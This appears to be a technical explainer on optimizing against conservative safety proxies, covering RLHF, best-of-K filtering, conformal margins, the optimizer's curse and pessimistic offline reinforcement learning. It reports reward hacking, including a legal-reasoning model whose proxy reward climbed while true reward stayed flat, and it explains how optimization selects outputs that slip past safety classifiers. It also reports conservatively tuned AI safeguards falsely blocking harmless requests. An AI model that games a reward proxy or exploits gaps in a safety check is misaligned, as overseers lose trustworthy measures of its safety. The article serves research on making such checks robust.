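# Optimizing against a conservative safety proxy: when it stays safe and when the bound is exploited

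## What a conservative safety proxy is and how optimization uses it

In machine learning, a safety proxy is a measurable stand-in for something developers care about but cannot measure often enough, usually the harm a system causes. A conservative safety proxy deliberately overstates harm or understates value, so that a system that looks acceptable by the proxy should actually be acceptable. Engineers use such proxies when they train robots, design water networks and keep language models from producing dangerous text. However, training and search move toward whatever scores well on the proxy, and some things score well only because the proxy is inaccurate for them.

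### True cost, proxy and error

The true cost of an output is the harm it causes. People can often determine it for a limited number of outputs. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a developer who might pay people to examine a few tens of thousands of a model's outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions it produces in use. For the rest, the developer has to rely on a proxy.

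*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses h(x) for the true cost of a decision x, where zero or less is acceptable, and ĥ(x) for the proxy. The proxy's error is s(x) = h(x) − ĥ(x). When the error is negative, the proxy overstates the harm, so any decision it accepts is acceptable. When the error is positive, the proxy understates the harm and can accept a harmful decision, one with ĥ(x) < 0 < h(x). In one of the paper's test problems, the proxy can accept a pipe design that leaves a junction of a water network below its minimum pressure, which only a slower simulation would reveal.

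A proxy is conservative where its error is zero or negative. Learned models are rarely conservative on their own, so developers add a margin q and accept a decision only if ĥ(x) + q ≤ 0. Suppose the proxy scores a design at −1 and the true cost is +1. A margin of 0.5 would still accept the design. A margin of 2 would reject it, but would also reject every safe design that scored between −2 and 0. For a proxy that estimates value instead of cost, the signs reverse, and the conservative error is to estimate too low.

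### How optimization acts on a model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and reward. The program follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

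Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) extends the method to qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers and record which answer people prefer. In a pair about the president of South Africa that Liu and colleagues reproduce, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the second answer won. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to give each answer a score r. The scores are fitted so that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores. The reward model is itself a proxy. Lambert says in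 the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model is at best correlated with how well a chatbot serves its users.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that maximizing the score alone tends to make responses worse. The usual objective therefore penalizes drift from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. It is the average of r minus β times the KL divergence between the policy π and π_ref. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and here it is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one favours outputs that the reference seldom gave. For example, if the new policy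 drops outputs that held half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in their old proportions, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Best-of-K selection generates K outputs from a model, rates them with a scoring function, and returns the one with the best score, without changing the model's weights. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), the function rates toxicity and the procedure returns the lowest-scoring text. A larger K means more optimization pressure because the output is chosen from more candidates. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning typically moves a model much further from its reference, in KL terms, than best-of-K sampling does.

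### Three conservative forms

A lower bound on value is useful when a policy has to learn from recorded data and cannot try actions out. If a robot learns only from old logs, an ordinary value estimate may be too high for a movement the logs don't contain, and the robot can't attempt the movement to correct the error. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) adds a training term that lowers the estimated value of actions the policy might favour, so the policy chooses actions using deliberately low estimates.

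A conservative safety proxy can also be an upper bound on cost. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) trains a network to predict the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot's fall. It reverses the sign of the term used to lower value estimates, so that the predicted probability comes out too high. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead gets an upper bound by adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost, and the bound tightens as the agent gathers experience.

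The third form is a classifier with a strict threshold. Ziegler and colleagues built one to stop a story generator from writing sentences in which a character gets hurt. It scores each sentence between 0 and 1, and the filter rejects anything above about 0.002. During training, the team also treated all examples that human labellers had marked "Unsure" as if they were injurious. On ordinary test data, the classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injurious texts and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. The generator could try again after a rejection, and human raters found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones.

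False alarms do more harm outside a story generator. Anthropic, an AI company, launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with safeguards that it described as tuned conservatively. It said they sometimes caught harmless requests and triggered, on average, in under 5% of sessions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% two months later to reduce false positives. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a more lenient detector, in which the same model rates the safety of its own conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, those ratings flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. This setting may be sensible for an inexpensive extra layer, but it is not conservative because it misses the other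 22%.

### Four ways into the optimization

The simplest use of a proxy is as a hard limit. In the problems that Thind and colleagues study, a solver minimizes an objective over decisions x that satisfy ĥ(x) + q ≤ 0. Going further below the limit than necessary doesn't improve the objective, so the best decision often lies exactly on the limit. If the proxy underestimates the true constraint value there, the decision violates the true limit. A limit can also apply to an average. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a cost model c to score harmfulness and maximizes average reward while keeping the average of c at or below a threshold d.

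Training can use the proxy as a penalty. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the form used in practice, which is to maximize the average of r − λ(c − d), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier adjusted during training. Whether a high enough λ keeps a system safe depends on the proxy. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), an overseer assigns each action a penalty Δ, and the system picks the action with the highest utility minus λΔ. A safe fallback action is always available. If every harmful action has a penalty of at least κ > 0, and no action beats the fallback by more than B in utility, then λ = B/κ is enough to rule out harm. If the overseer gives even one harmful action no penalty, the theorem does not provide a sufficient λ, because raising λ has no effect on that action's score.

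A proxy used as a filter discards samples without changing the model that generates them. Ziegler and colleagues sample a sentence, discard it if its score is over the threshold, and sample again. Their filter rejected 50–60% of sentences. Because the generator isn't trained on the rejections, it cannot drift toward texts that fool the classifier. Filtering therefore applies far less optimization pressure than training does, but harmful outputs that score below the threshold still pass.

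The proxy can also be the objective itself. Conservative Q-learning trains a policy to maximize a lower bound on value, and best-of-K selection picks the sample with the best toxicity score. Optimization then favors any improvement in the score, however small, and doesn't stop at a threshold.

One proxy can fill several of these roles. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use their failure predictor as a constraint in the policy update, which they solve by turning the constraint into a weighted penalty. When the robot acts, they also use the predictor to filter its actions, redrawing any action whose predicted risk is over a threshold, up to 100 times. If every sampled action is over the threshold, the robot still takes the least risky one.

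### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The worry about optimizing a proxy is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control. In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their goal.

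Machine-learning researchers call the same failure reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift of probability toward outputs that raise the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. Early in training, outputs with high proxy scores are usually good. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward outputs that the proxy's training data barely covered, where superficial features determine the score. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A reward-hacking model can still get high proxy scores on new examples.

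*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning whose proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 over roughly 15,000 reward calls while its true reward stayed flat. The surface features the proxy favoured shifted as intended. Over the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Other researchers have plotted true reward against distance from the reference policy and found that it can rise and then fall as the distance grows.

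Conservatism is one answer to Goodhart's law. If a proxy never overstates value, then a policy that raises its proxy score to 5 has a true value of at least 5, however it reached that score. The argument is sound, but it requires that the proxy never overstate value, and the guarantees people give for conservative proxies are often weaker than that.

### What a bound can claim

The strongest claim is that h(x) ≤ ĥ(x) for every x. The bound then covers whatever output an optimizer selects, however hard it searches. Kumar and colleagues prove something close to this for the simpler version of their method. If the penalty is large enough, then with high probability over the data, the estimate lies below the true value for every action in every state that the data contain. The proof assumes that the data include each of those actions at least occasionally, and that the program can represent the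 estimates exactly, as a table would.

A weaker claim is that the bound holds with a stated probability for a random case. Conformal prediction, a standard statistical technique, provides this with few assumptions. Given 99 fresh cases from the same source as future ones, the method computes the proxy's error on each and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin. For a new case from that source, the proxy plus the margin then covers the true cost with a probability of at least 90%. Statisticians call this probability the bound's coverage. Because coverage is an average over cases, the failures could be scattered harmlessly or concentrated in the region that a particular objective rewards.

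Some bounds hold only on average. Kumar and colleagues prefer a second version of their method in practice because it underestimates less. It guarantees that its estimate for each state does not exceed the policy's average value there, but it may overrate individual actions, especially those common in the data. Safe RLHF likewise limits average cost, so many mild responses can offset a few very harmful ones.

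A safety guarantee can combine a claim about an average with a claim about probability, and the two are easy to confuse. Chittepu and colleagues test a trained model on held-out data, add an allowance for sampling error to its average cost, and release the model only if the total is within the limit. They can then state with, for example, 95% confidence that the average cost is acceptable, but this does not mean that 95% of responses are acceptable. The cost is a score from a cost model, so the test corrects for sampling error but not for errors in how the cost model judges harm.

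A bound that holds everywhere also holds for random cases and on average, but neither of the weaker claims implies the stronger one. The difference matters little when a system only reads the proxy, but a great deal when something optimizes against it, because the selected output is neither a random case nor an average. A bound that holds everywhere applies directly to that output, while the weaker bounds can ensure its safety only with a further argument that connects it to the cases for which they were shown to hold.

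## Why a bound that holds for random cases fails at the one an optimizer picks

Suppose a safety classifier wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe outputs, so an unsafe output drawn at random has a 5% chance of being accepted. An optimizer instead compares many outputs and returns one with a good score. An unsafe output survives this selection only if the classifier wrongly gave it a good score, so any unsafe output that remains is one of the classifier's mistakes. The optimizer can select these mistakes without any information about where they are, because it selects for good scores.

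A numerical proxy has the same problem. An output can score low because it is harmless or because the proxy's error s is large, so choosing low scores tends to choose large errors. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) shows that even with one candidate, accepting it only if it looks better is enough to bias an unbiased measurement. Suppose a new version of a system is worse than the current one by e, and the measured difference has normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation e. The new version looks better only when the noise exceeds e, and in those cases the noise averages 1.53e.

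### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its usual name in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Someone who always chooses this way should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

In the simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and their estimates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. That average rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the example and gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option that is truly best. A's estimate is at least as high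 as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. The noise doesn't affect which option is B, so B's overestimate averages zero, and A's must average zero or more.

The effect shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the winner then tends to be the best option. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and at three standard deviations it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. They had originally reported 0.22 for one standard deviation because of an error in the simulation.

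Correlation between the estimates matters too. If one mistaken assumption raises every option's estimate by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and selection cannot exploit the mistake. (Several judges that all misjudge the same output are a different matter, since averaging their scores leaves the mistake in place.)

Smith and Winkler's remedy is for the analyst to combine each estimate with a prior belief about how valuable such options usually are, then pick the option with the best combined value. This removes the optimizer's curse if the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get this prior. That's a fair question for a safety proxy too. The prior would have to describe how harmful outputs are in whatever region the optimizer reaches, and developers use a proxy because they don't know that.

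### How the error grows with the number of candidates

If an optimizer tries K unsafe candidates on the classifier that accepts 5% of unsafe outputs, and each passes independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^K. That chance is 5% for K = 1, 51% for K = 14 and 99.4% for K = 100. The optimizer returns the passing candidate with the highest reward. If unsafe candidates tend to have higher rewards, as when raters prefer complete answers and some complete answers are dangerous, the optimizer will usually return an unsafe candidate once one has passed.

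If the number of candidates is fixed at K, a simple correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by K. With 100 candidates and an acceptable rate of 0.05, the rate for each candidate is 0.0005, and the chance that none passes returns to about 95%. The correction also works when the candidates aren't independent, because the chance that at least one passes can't exceed the sum of the individual chances.

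The correction requires more calibration data. A conformal margin with an error rate of α needs roughly 1/α calibration cases, so keeping the overall error rate at 5% takes about 20 cases for one candidate, 2,000 for 100 candidates and 20 million for a million candidates. The developer also has to know K, the number of candidates. K is obvious in best-of-K selection, but training by gradient steps moves through a continuous range of policies, so there is no list of candidates to count.

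For a numerical score, the corresponding quantity is the largest error among the K candidates. Suppose that each error s_i is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let M be the largest of them. A bound on the average of M follows in a few steps:

- For any positive number t, e^(tM) is one of the K terms e^(t·s_i), so it is no larger than their sum.
- Each of those terms averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tM) is at most K·e^(t²σ²/2).
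- The exponential function curves upward, so e raised to the average of tM is no larger than the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives: average of M ≤ (ln K)/t + tσ²/2.
- The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln K).

Nobel (2023) points out in *Gaussian Extreme Values* that the result doesn't require the errors to be independent. The formula gives 2.1 standard deviations for ten candidates, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. The true averages for independent errors are somewhat lower, at 1.54 for ten and 4.86 for a million. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) advise in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* against using the formula as an approximation unless the number of candidates is "fantastically large".

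Overestimating the average largest error makes a margin safer, but a developer needs a margin above that average, because the largest error will often exceed it. With the correction above, covering all K candidates at once with 95% probability requires margins of about 2.6, 3.9 and 5.3 standard deviations at ten, a thousand and a million candidates. Going from a thousand candidates to a million therefore adds less than one and a half standard deviations, an increase many applications could tolerate.

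The largest error grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, if errors follow a normal distribution, because large errors are then extremely rare. Under the Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, the median of the largest error is about 0.46K by DasGupta and colleagues' formula. For a million candidates, that is around 460,000 units, compared with about five under the normal distribution. Few developers can tell from a test set which kind of tail their proxy's errors have, because the errors that matter are too rare to appear in it. The calculation also assumes that σ is the same for every candidate, but an optimizer can move to regions where the proxy is less accurate than it was on the test data.

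### Noisy scores and accurate models

Hu and Tang measured the curse in language models that try to improve themselves. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its own instructions, scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The researchers then compared the final score with accuracy on 600 questions that had not been used in any round. The score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

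Their formula for the expected overstatement of the best candidate's gain, on fresh questions, multiplies three quantities: the share of the variance in candidates' scores that is due to noise, the standard deviation of those scores, and the average maximum of K standard normal draws. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies and the noise each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points, with half of their variance due to noise, and the best of four candidates looks about 0.5 × 7.1 × 1.03 ≈ 3.6 points better than it is.

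In these runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they would have replaced. Hu and Tang analyze the extreme case, where every proposal is equally harmful and the loop draws fresh questions each round. The system then gets worse on average, even though every change it accepts shows a measured gain. Trying more candidates per round makes it more likely to accept a harmful change.

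Such gains can also appear by chance in ordinary prompt optimization. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) simulates a search that scores nine prompts on the same 100 questions when none is better than the original. The highest-scoring one still shows a median gain of 2.6 points.

A larger test set reduces this kind of error, because sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but it does not remove errors that the proxy makes consistently. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities to increase employment, with no assignment able to do better than a random one. Following the usual procedure, they fitted a model to past placements, chose the assignment that the model rated best and used the model to estimate the benefit.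 The estimated gain was around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% that published studies had reported for real placements.

A common defence is to choose the policy with one model and evaluate it with another trained on separate data. This works if the errors are random, because the two models then make different ones. But flexible models need regularization, which pulls their predictions toward zero where data are scarce. Two models trained on separate halves of the data do this in the same places, so the second repeats the first one's errors and the evaluation misses them. Bastani and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be small and stable on the historical data but large under the policy that optimization chooses. Of the 55 papers they found from the past decade of *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, all but two relied on this kind of evaluation.

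For some problems, no algorithm can optimize well from random samples alone. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) considers tasks such as choosing k advertisements with overlapping audiences to reach as many people as possible. From random sets of advertisements and the number of people each set reached, a learner can accurately predict the reach of further random sets. If the audiences are known, a standard algorithm finds a choice that reaches at least 63% of the maximum. But no algorithm that has only the samples can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum, however long it computes and whatever distribution the samples come from.

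The proof hides a good group of k advertisements among many bad ones. In small samples, good and bad advertisements add the same amount of reach. Large samples almost always contain enough advertisements of a third kind to reach everyone, which again hides the difference. A predictor can therefore be right about nearly every random set without any information about which group is good. The difference appears only in sets made up mostly of good advertisements, which random sampling almost never produces and which an optimizer would have to find.

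### Exact coverage with any violation rate

Thind and colleagues prove that a conformal margin on a safety limit can have exactly its stated coverage on random inputs, while the share of decisions the optimizer selects that violate the true limit can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

In their example, a decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The true constraint is h = u + v − 1, so a decision is safe if u and v add up to no more than 1. The proxy, ĥ = v − 1, leaves out u, so its error is u. If calibration points are spread evenly over the unit square, 90% of them have an error below 0.9, so with plenty of calibration data the margin for 90% coverage is very close to 0.9. The system then accepts a decision if v − 1 + 0.9 ≤ 0, which means v ≤ 0.1.

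Suppose a solver minimizes βu − v, where β varies from task to task. The −v term rewards a large v, so the solver always sets v to its limit, 0.1. If β is positive, the solver chooses u = 0, and the true constraint is −0.9, which is safe. If β is negative, it chooses u = 1, and the true constraint is 0.1, which is a violation. The violation rate is therefore the share of tasks with a negative β, and the calibration data contain no information about that share.

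Dividing the error rate by the number of candidates doesn't help here, because the solver chooses from infinitely many. A 99% margin lowers the limit to v = 0.01, but the solver still picks u = 1 whenever β is negative. Violations are just as frequent, though they shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, which may be worth having if a small excess does little harm.

The proxy in this example fails because it leaves out u, which the objective rewards. It also understates the constraint everywhere, but Thind and colleagues show that this isn't the cause, because the same argument goes through for the proxy v − ½, whose average error over the square is zero. The theorem shows that safety can't be inferred from the coverage figure alone, but it doesn't imply that optimization always finds the errors, since it also allows violation rates below 10%.

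C-MICL, an existing method that adds a conformal margin to this kind of problem, comes with a proof that the returned decision is safe with a stated probability. According to Thind and colleagues, the proof assumes that, among truly safe decisions and separately among unsafe ones, whether the optimization problem accepts a decision is independent of whether the margin covers its error. This assumption is demanding because an unsafe decision can pass the limit only if its error is larger than the margin, so no unsafe decision is both accepted and covered.

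### Why reweighting the calibration data fails

When calibration data differ from the cases a system meets in use, statisticians often correct for the difference by weighting the calibration examples. If some kind of output makes up 10% of the calibration data and 20% of the cases in use, each calibration example of that kind counts double. The weight is the probability of that kind of output in use divided by its probability in the calibration data, so the method requires that any output that can occur in use can also occur in the calibration data.

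An optimizer breaks this requirement when the constraint is active, meaning that the returned decision lies exactly on the limit. In the square, every returned decision lies on the line v = 0.1. A line has no area, so a random point has zero probability of landing on it, and there are no calibration examples there to count more heavily. Thind and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the constraint is active and the proxy's errors vary continuously. The ratio fails to exist even if the constraint is active for only some objectives. In one set of their experiments, it was active for 64% of the returned decisions in one engineering problem and 70% in another.

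Best-of-K selection is milder because it picks from K ordinary samples and so can't return any output more than K times as often as the model generates it. The weights therefore exist and never exceed K, which is also why dividing the error rate by K works there.

### Coverage on random and selected decisions

Thind and colleagues tested the effect on three engineering problems, each with a slower simulation that supplies the true constraint. The problems are a methane reactor that must produce a minimum flow of benzene, the Williams–Otto chemical plant, which also has a minimum product flow, and the Hanoi water network mentioned earlier. The researchers had fitted the proxies to overestimate the constraint at most training points, so the proxies were conservative even without the margin. For each problem, they did five runs and optimized 200 objectives in each run.

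| Problem | Violation rate without a margin | Violation rate with a conformal margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 0.488 | 0.485 |
| Williams–Otto plant | 0.366 | 0.352 |
| Hanoi water network | 0.507 | 0.485 |

On random inputs, the same margins achieved coverage of 0.889 to 0.940, close to the intended 0.90, but they hardly changed the violation rate at the decisions the solver returned. In six of the fifteen runs, adding the margin slightly raised that rate. In two of those six, calibration had produced a slightly negative margin, which loosens the limit. In the other four, the margin was positive but moved the solver to different decisions, a few more of which were unsafe. The rates count every violation equally, however small, so they don't measure how much harm the unsafe decisions would do.

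These results might be due not to selection but to a proxy that is poor near the limit, where any decision would do badly. To check, the researchers ran a separate experiment on the reactor and the Williams–Otto plant, with two kinds of proxy (a symbolic formula and a neural network) and two kinds of margin. They measured coverage on random inputs, on the decisions returned for 100 random objectives, and on a control group of random inputs as close to the limit as the returned decisions.

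Random inputs had coverage of 0.895 or better in all 30 runs. At the returned decisions, coverage fell below 0.90 in 26 runs and went as low as 0.17. It was lower than in the control group in almost every run, by 0.12 to 0.70. Closeness to the limit therefore can't account for most of the loss. The returned decisions differ from the control points in that an objective picked them out. (For one combination of proxy and margin, the researchers found no control points in three of the five runs, so the comparison is incomplete there.)

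They then weakened the push toward the limit by adding a penalty to each objective that pulled the solver toward a fixed point well within the true constraint. As they raised the penalty's weight in steps from 0 to 1,000, coverage at the returned decisions rose, reaching 1.00 in 28 of the 30 runs. The proxy and the margin stayed the same throughout, so the failures depended on where the objective sent the solver. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of weaker pressure from that of a better destination, because the fixed point was an average of training inputs with low true constraint values. Still, together with the control group, it is strong evidence that selection causes the loss of coverage.

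### What a stricter margin costs

The obvious response is to ask for more than 90% coverage, which Thind and colleagues tried on the methane reactor with a constant margin. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage at the returned decisions over five runs.

| Target coverage | Symbolic formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50–0.68 | 0.15–0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.53–0.71 | 0.19–0.60 |
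| 0.95 | 0.58–0.78 | 0.46–0.74 |
| 0.98 | 0.63–0.80 | 0.46–0.84 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.76–0.96 |

With the symbolic formula, raising the target from 0.80 to 0.98 did little for coverage, but raising it to 0.99 made coverage complete. Objective values at 0.99 were 19.9% to 25.7% worse than at the 0.90 target. With the neural network, the 0.99 target made objective values 3.3% to 11.8% worse, and coverage still fell short by 0.03 to 0.23. On random inputs, the two proxies had nearly the same coverage at this target (0.99 for the formula and 0.985 to 1.00 for the network), so a developer who tested only on random inputs could not have told which margin was sufficient.

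The drawback of a constant margin is that it has to be large enough for the worst decision the solver might return, and it then restricts every other decision by the same amount. Thind and colleagues' method instead sets the margin by checking decisions the solver has returned.

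## When a pessimistic estimate guarantees a good result

If a lower bound on value holds for every option at once, an optimizer has no overestimates to exploit. The option with the highest bound is at least as good as its bound, and a short derivation gives an upper limit on how much value is lost by choosing this cautiously.

### Why a valid lower bound can't overstate the result

Let V(π) be the true value of a policy π and L(π) a lower bound on it, computed from data. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest L, and let π′ be any policy that the developer wants to compare it with, such as the best possible one. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, split the loss from choosing π̂ into three parts:

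V(π′) − V(π̂) = [V(π′) − L(π′)] + [L(π′) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The L terms cancel, so the equation holds whether or not L is a good bound. The parts behave as follows:

- L(π′) − L(π̂) is zero or negative, because π̂ has the highest L.
- L(π̂) − V(π̂) is the amount by which L overstates the selected policy. It is zero or negative if L is a valid lower bound.
- V(π′) − L(π′) is the gap between truth and bound at the comparison policy, and it is all that remains.

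The loss is therefore at most V(π′) − L(π′).

If we replace L with an ordinary unbiased estimate, the estimate will on average overstate the value of the option the optimizer chooses, which is called the optimizer's curse. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives an example where a worthless action looks best only because it was tried so few times that its average happened to come out high.

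The bound can be very loose for every policy except π′ without weakening the guarantee against π′. But if it is very loose at π′ too, the guarantee isn't useful. For example, if rewards are never negative, L = 0 is a valid bound for every policy, but it guarantees only that the loss is at most the value of π′.

### A two-arm example

Suppose that two options, called arms, pay rewards between 0 and 1. We estimate A's average reward as 0.70 ± 0.05 and B's as 0.85 ± 0.40, and both ranges contain the true averages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives margins of this size after about 880 trials of A and 14 of B, with 95% confidence that both ranges contain the true averages.

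A's lower bound is 0.65 and B's is 0.45, so a developer who chooses by lower bound picks A, although B has the higher estimate. The developer can then count on an average reward of at least 0.65.

The guarantee against B is weak. B's range extends to 1.25, but no reward exceeds 1, so the derivation limits the loss to 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Comparing the two options directly gives a tighter limit here. A's reward is at least 0.65 and B's is at most 1, so the loss is at most 0.35, which is still more than half of A's guaranteed reward. If both estimates are exactly right, pessimism loses 0.15, and only more trials of B could reveal that.

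The guarantee is much stronger against a well-tested arm. An arm with margin b has a true value at most 2b above its lower bound, so the loss against any third arm with a margin of 0.05 would be at most 0.10. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes this inequality as folklore and notes that it holds whatever the structure of the problem.

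Picking B would guarantee a reward of only 0.45. But A's reward is at most 0.75, so picking B could lose at most 0.30, slightly less than the 0.35 that picking A risks. Pessimism maximizes the guaranteed reward, but it doesn't always minimize the worst-case regret.

### Pessimistic value iteration

In most reinforcement learning, an action also affects which situations come next, so an overestimate at a late step can mislead every choice before it. Jin and colleagues extend pessimism to tasks of H steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, starts at the last step and works backward. At each step, it does the following for every state and action:

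1. It uses the data to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, which it has already computed.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ, which is larger where the data are scarcer.
3. It limits the result to the range between zero and the highest total reward still possible.

In each state, the policy then takes the action with the highest result, and the algorithm uses that result as the state's value when it moves one step back.

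The penalties are valid if, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every estimate in the first stage is within Γ of what perfect knowledge of the environment would give. This has to hold for all states, actions and steps at once, because the policy selects the highest-scoring action in every state.

When the penalties are valid, the loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the total penalty that the best policy would meet on average. The factor of two arises because an estimate may already be too low by the full penalty, Γ, before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. Suppose a task has three steps, with a penalty of 0.05 at each step along the best policy's route and 0.50 everywhere else. The loss is then at most 2 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.30, out of a possible total reward of 3. The 0.50 penalties don't affect this limit because the best policy never meets them.

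Smaller valid penalties give a better guarantee. If the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for each state-action pair, a simple penalty is proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of times the pair appears in the data. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this overly pessimistic and describes a penalty that depends on how much outcomes vary, so actions with predictable results are penalized less.

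Large problems have too many states to estimate each one separately. Jin and colleagues treat the case in which rewards and transitions are linear in a known list of features φ. The penalty is then c·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is a matrix that adds up the feature combinations in the data and c sets the confidence level. The penalty is large for combinations that are rare in the data. With one feature for each state–action pair, it reduces to c/√(n+1). Pessimistic value iteration subtracts this quantity from its estimates, whereas algorithms that learn by trial and error often add it as a bonus to encourage exploration of what they know little about.

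### Why the data need to cover only one good policy

Many earlier guarantees for learning from recorded data required the data to cover everything any policy might do. The loss bound above depends only on penalties in the situations the best policy encounters and for the actions it takes, so a pessimistic method needs good data only for those. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call these two requirements all-policy and single-policy coverage.

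Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, measure single-policy coverage by a number C*. It is the smallest number for which the best policy visits every state–action pair at most C* times as often as the pair appears in the data. If the best policy spends 20% of its time on a pair that makes up 2% of the data, C* is at least 10. If the data come from the best policy, C* is 1.

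For a problem of fixed size, their bound on the loss of a pessimistic algorithm depends only on C*/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. Data with ten times worse coverage can therefore give the same guarantee if there are ten times as many steps. Their bound for plain imitation of the data contains a term proportional to C* − 1 that doesn't shrink with more data, because imitation copies the recorded mistakes. When C* is 1, this term disappears, and no algorithm can improve much on imitation in the worst case.

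The data have to cover states and actions, not whole sequences of them. Jiang and Xie give the example of a task with one state and two actions, where the data come from choosing actions at random. A particular sequence of 20 actions has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a recorded run, so a method that evaluates policies by reweighting whole runs would need an enormous number of runs. But each action appears in about half of all steps, so a method that estimates values for states and actions soon has enough data.

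If the best policy relies on an action that the data never contain, C* is infinite. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. The developer can still compare the result with a policy that the data do cover. If the records come from careful human operators, for example, a pessimistic policy should perform at worst slightly below them, provided that its bounds are valid, and tight for the states the operators visit and the actions they take there.

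### What happens when the assumptions fail

Li and colleagues build their bounds from a confidence set, which contains all the models that are plausible given the data. A policy's lower bound is its value under the least favourable model in the set. If the true model is in the set, the bound holds for every policy. The bounds can fail only if the set leaves out the true model, so comparing a million policies is no riskier than comparing ten. Separate 95% bounds for each policy don't have this property.

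One invalid bound can cause a bad choice, even when the other arm's bound is accurate. In the two-arm example, suppose the developer gives B a margin of 0.10 instead of 0.40. B's lower bound rises to 0.75, so the developer picks B under the pessimistic rule and expects a value of at least 0.75, but B's true value may be only 0.45.

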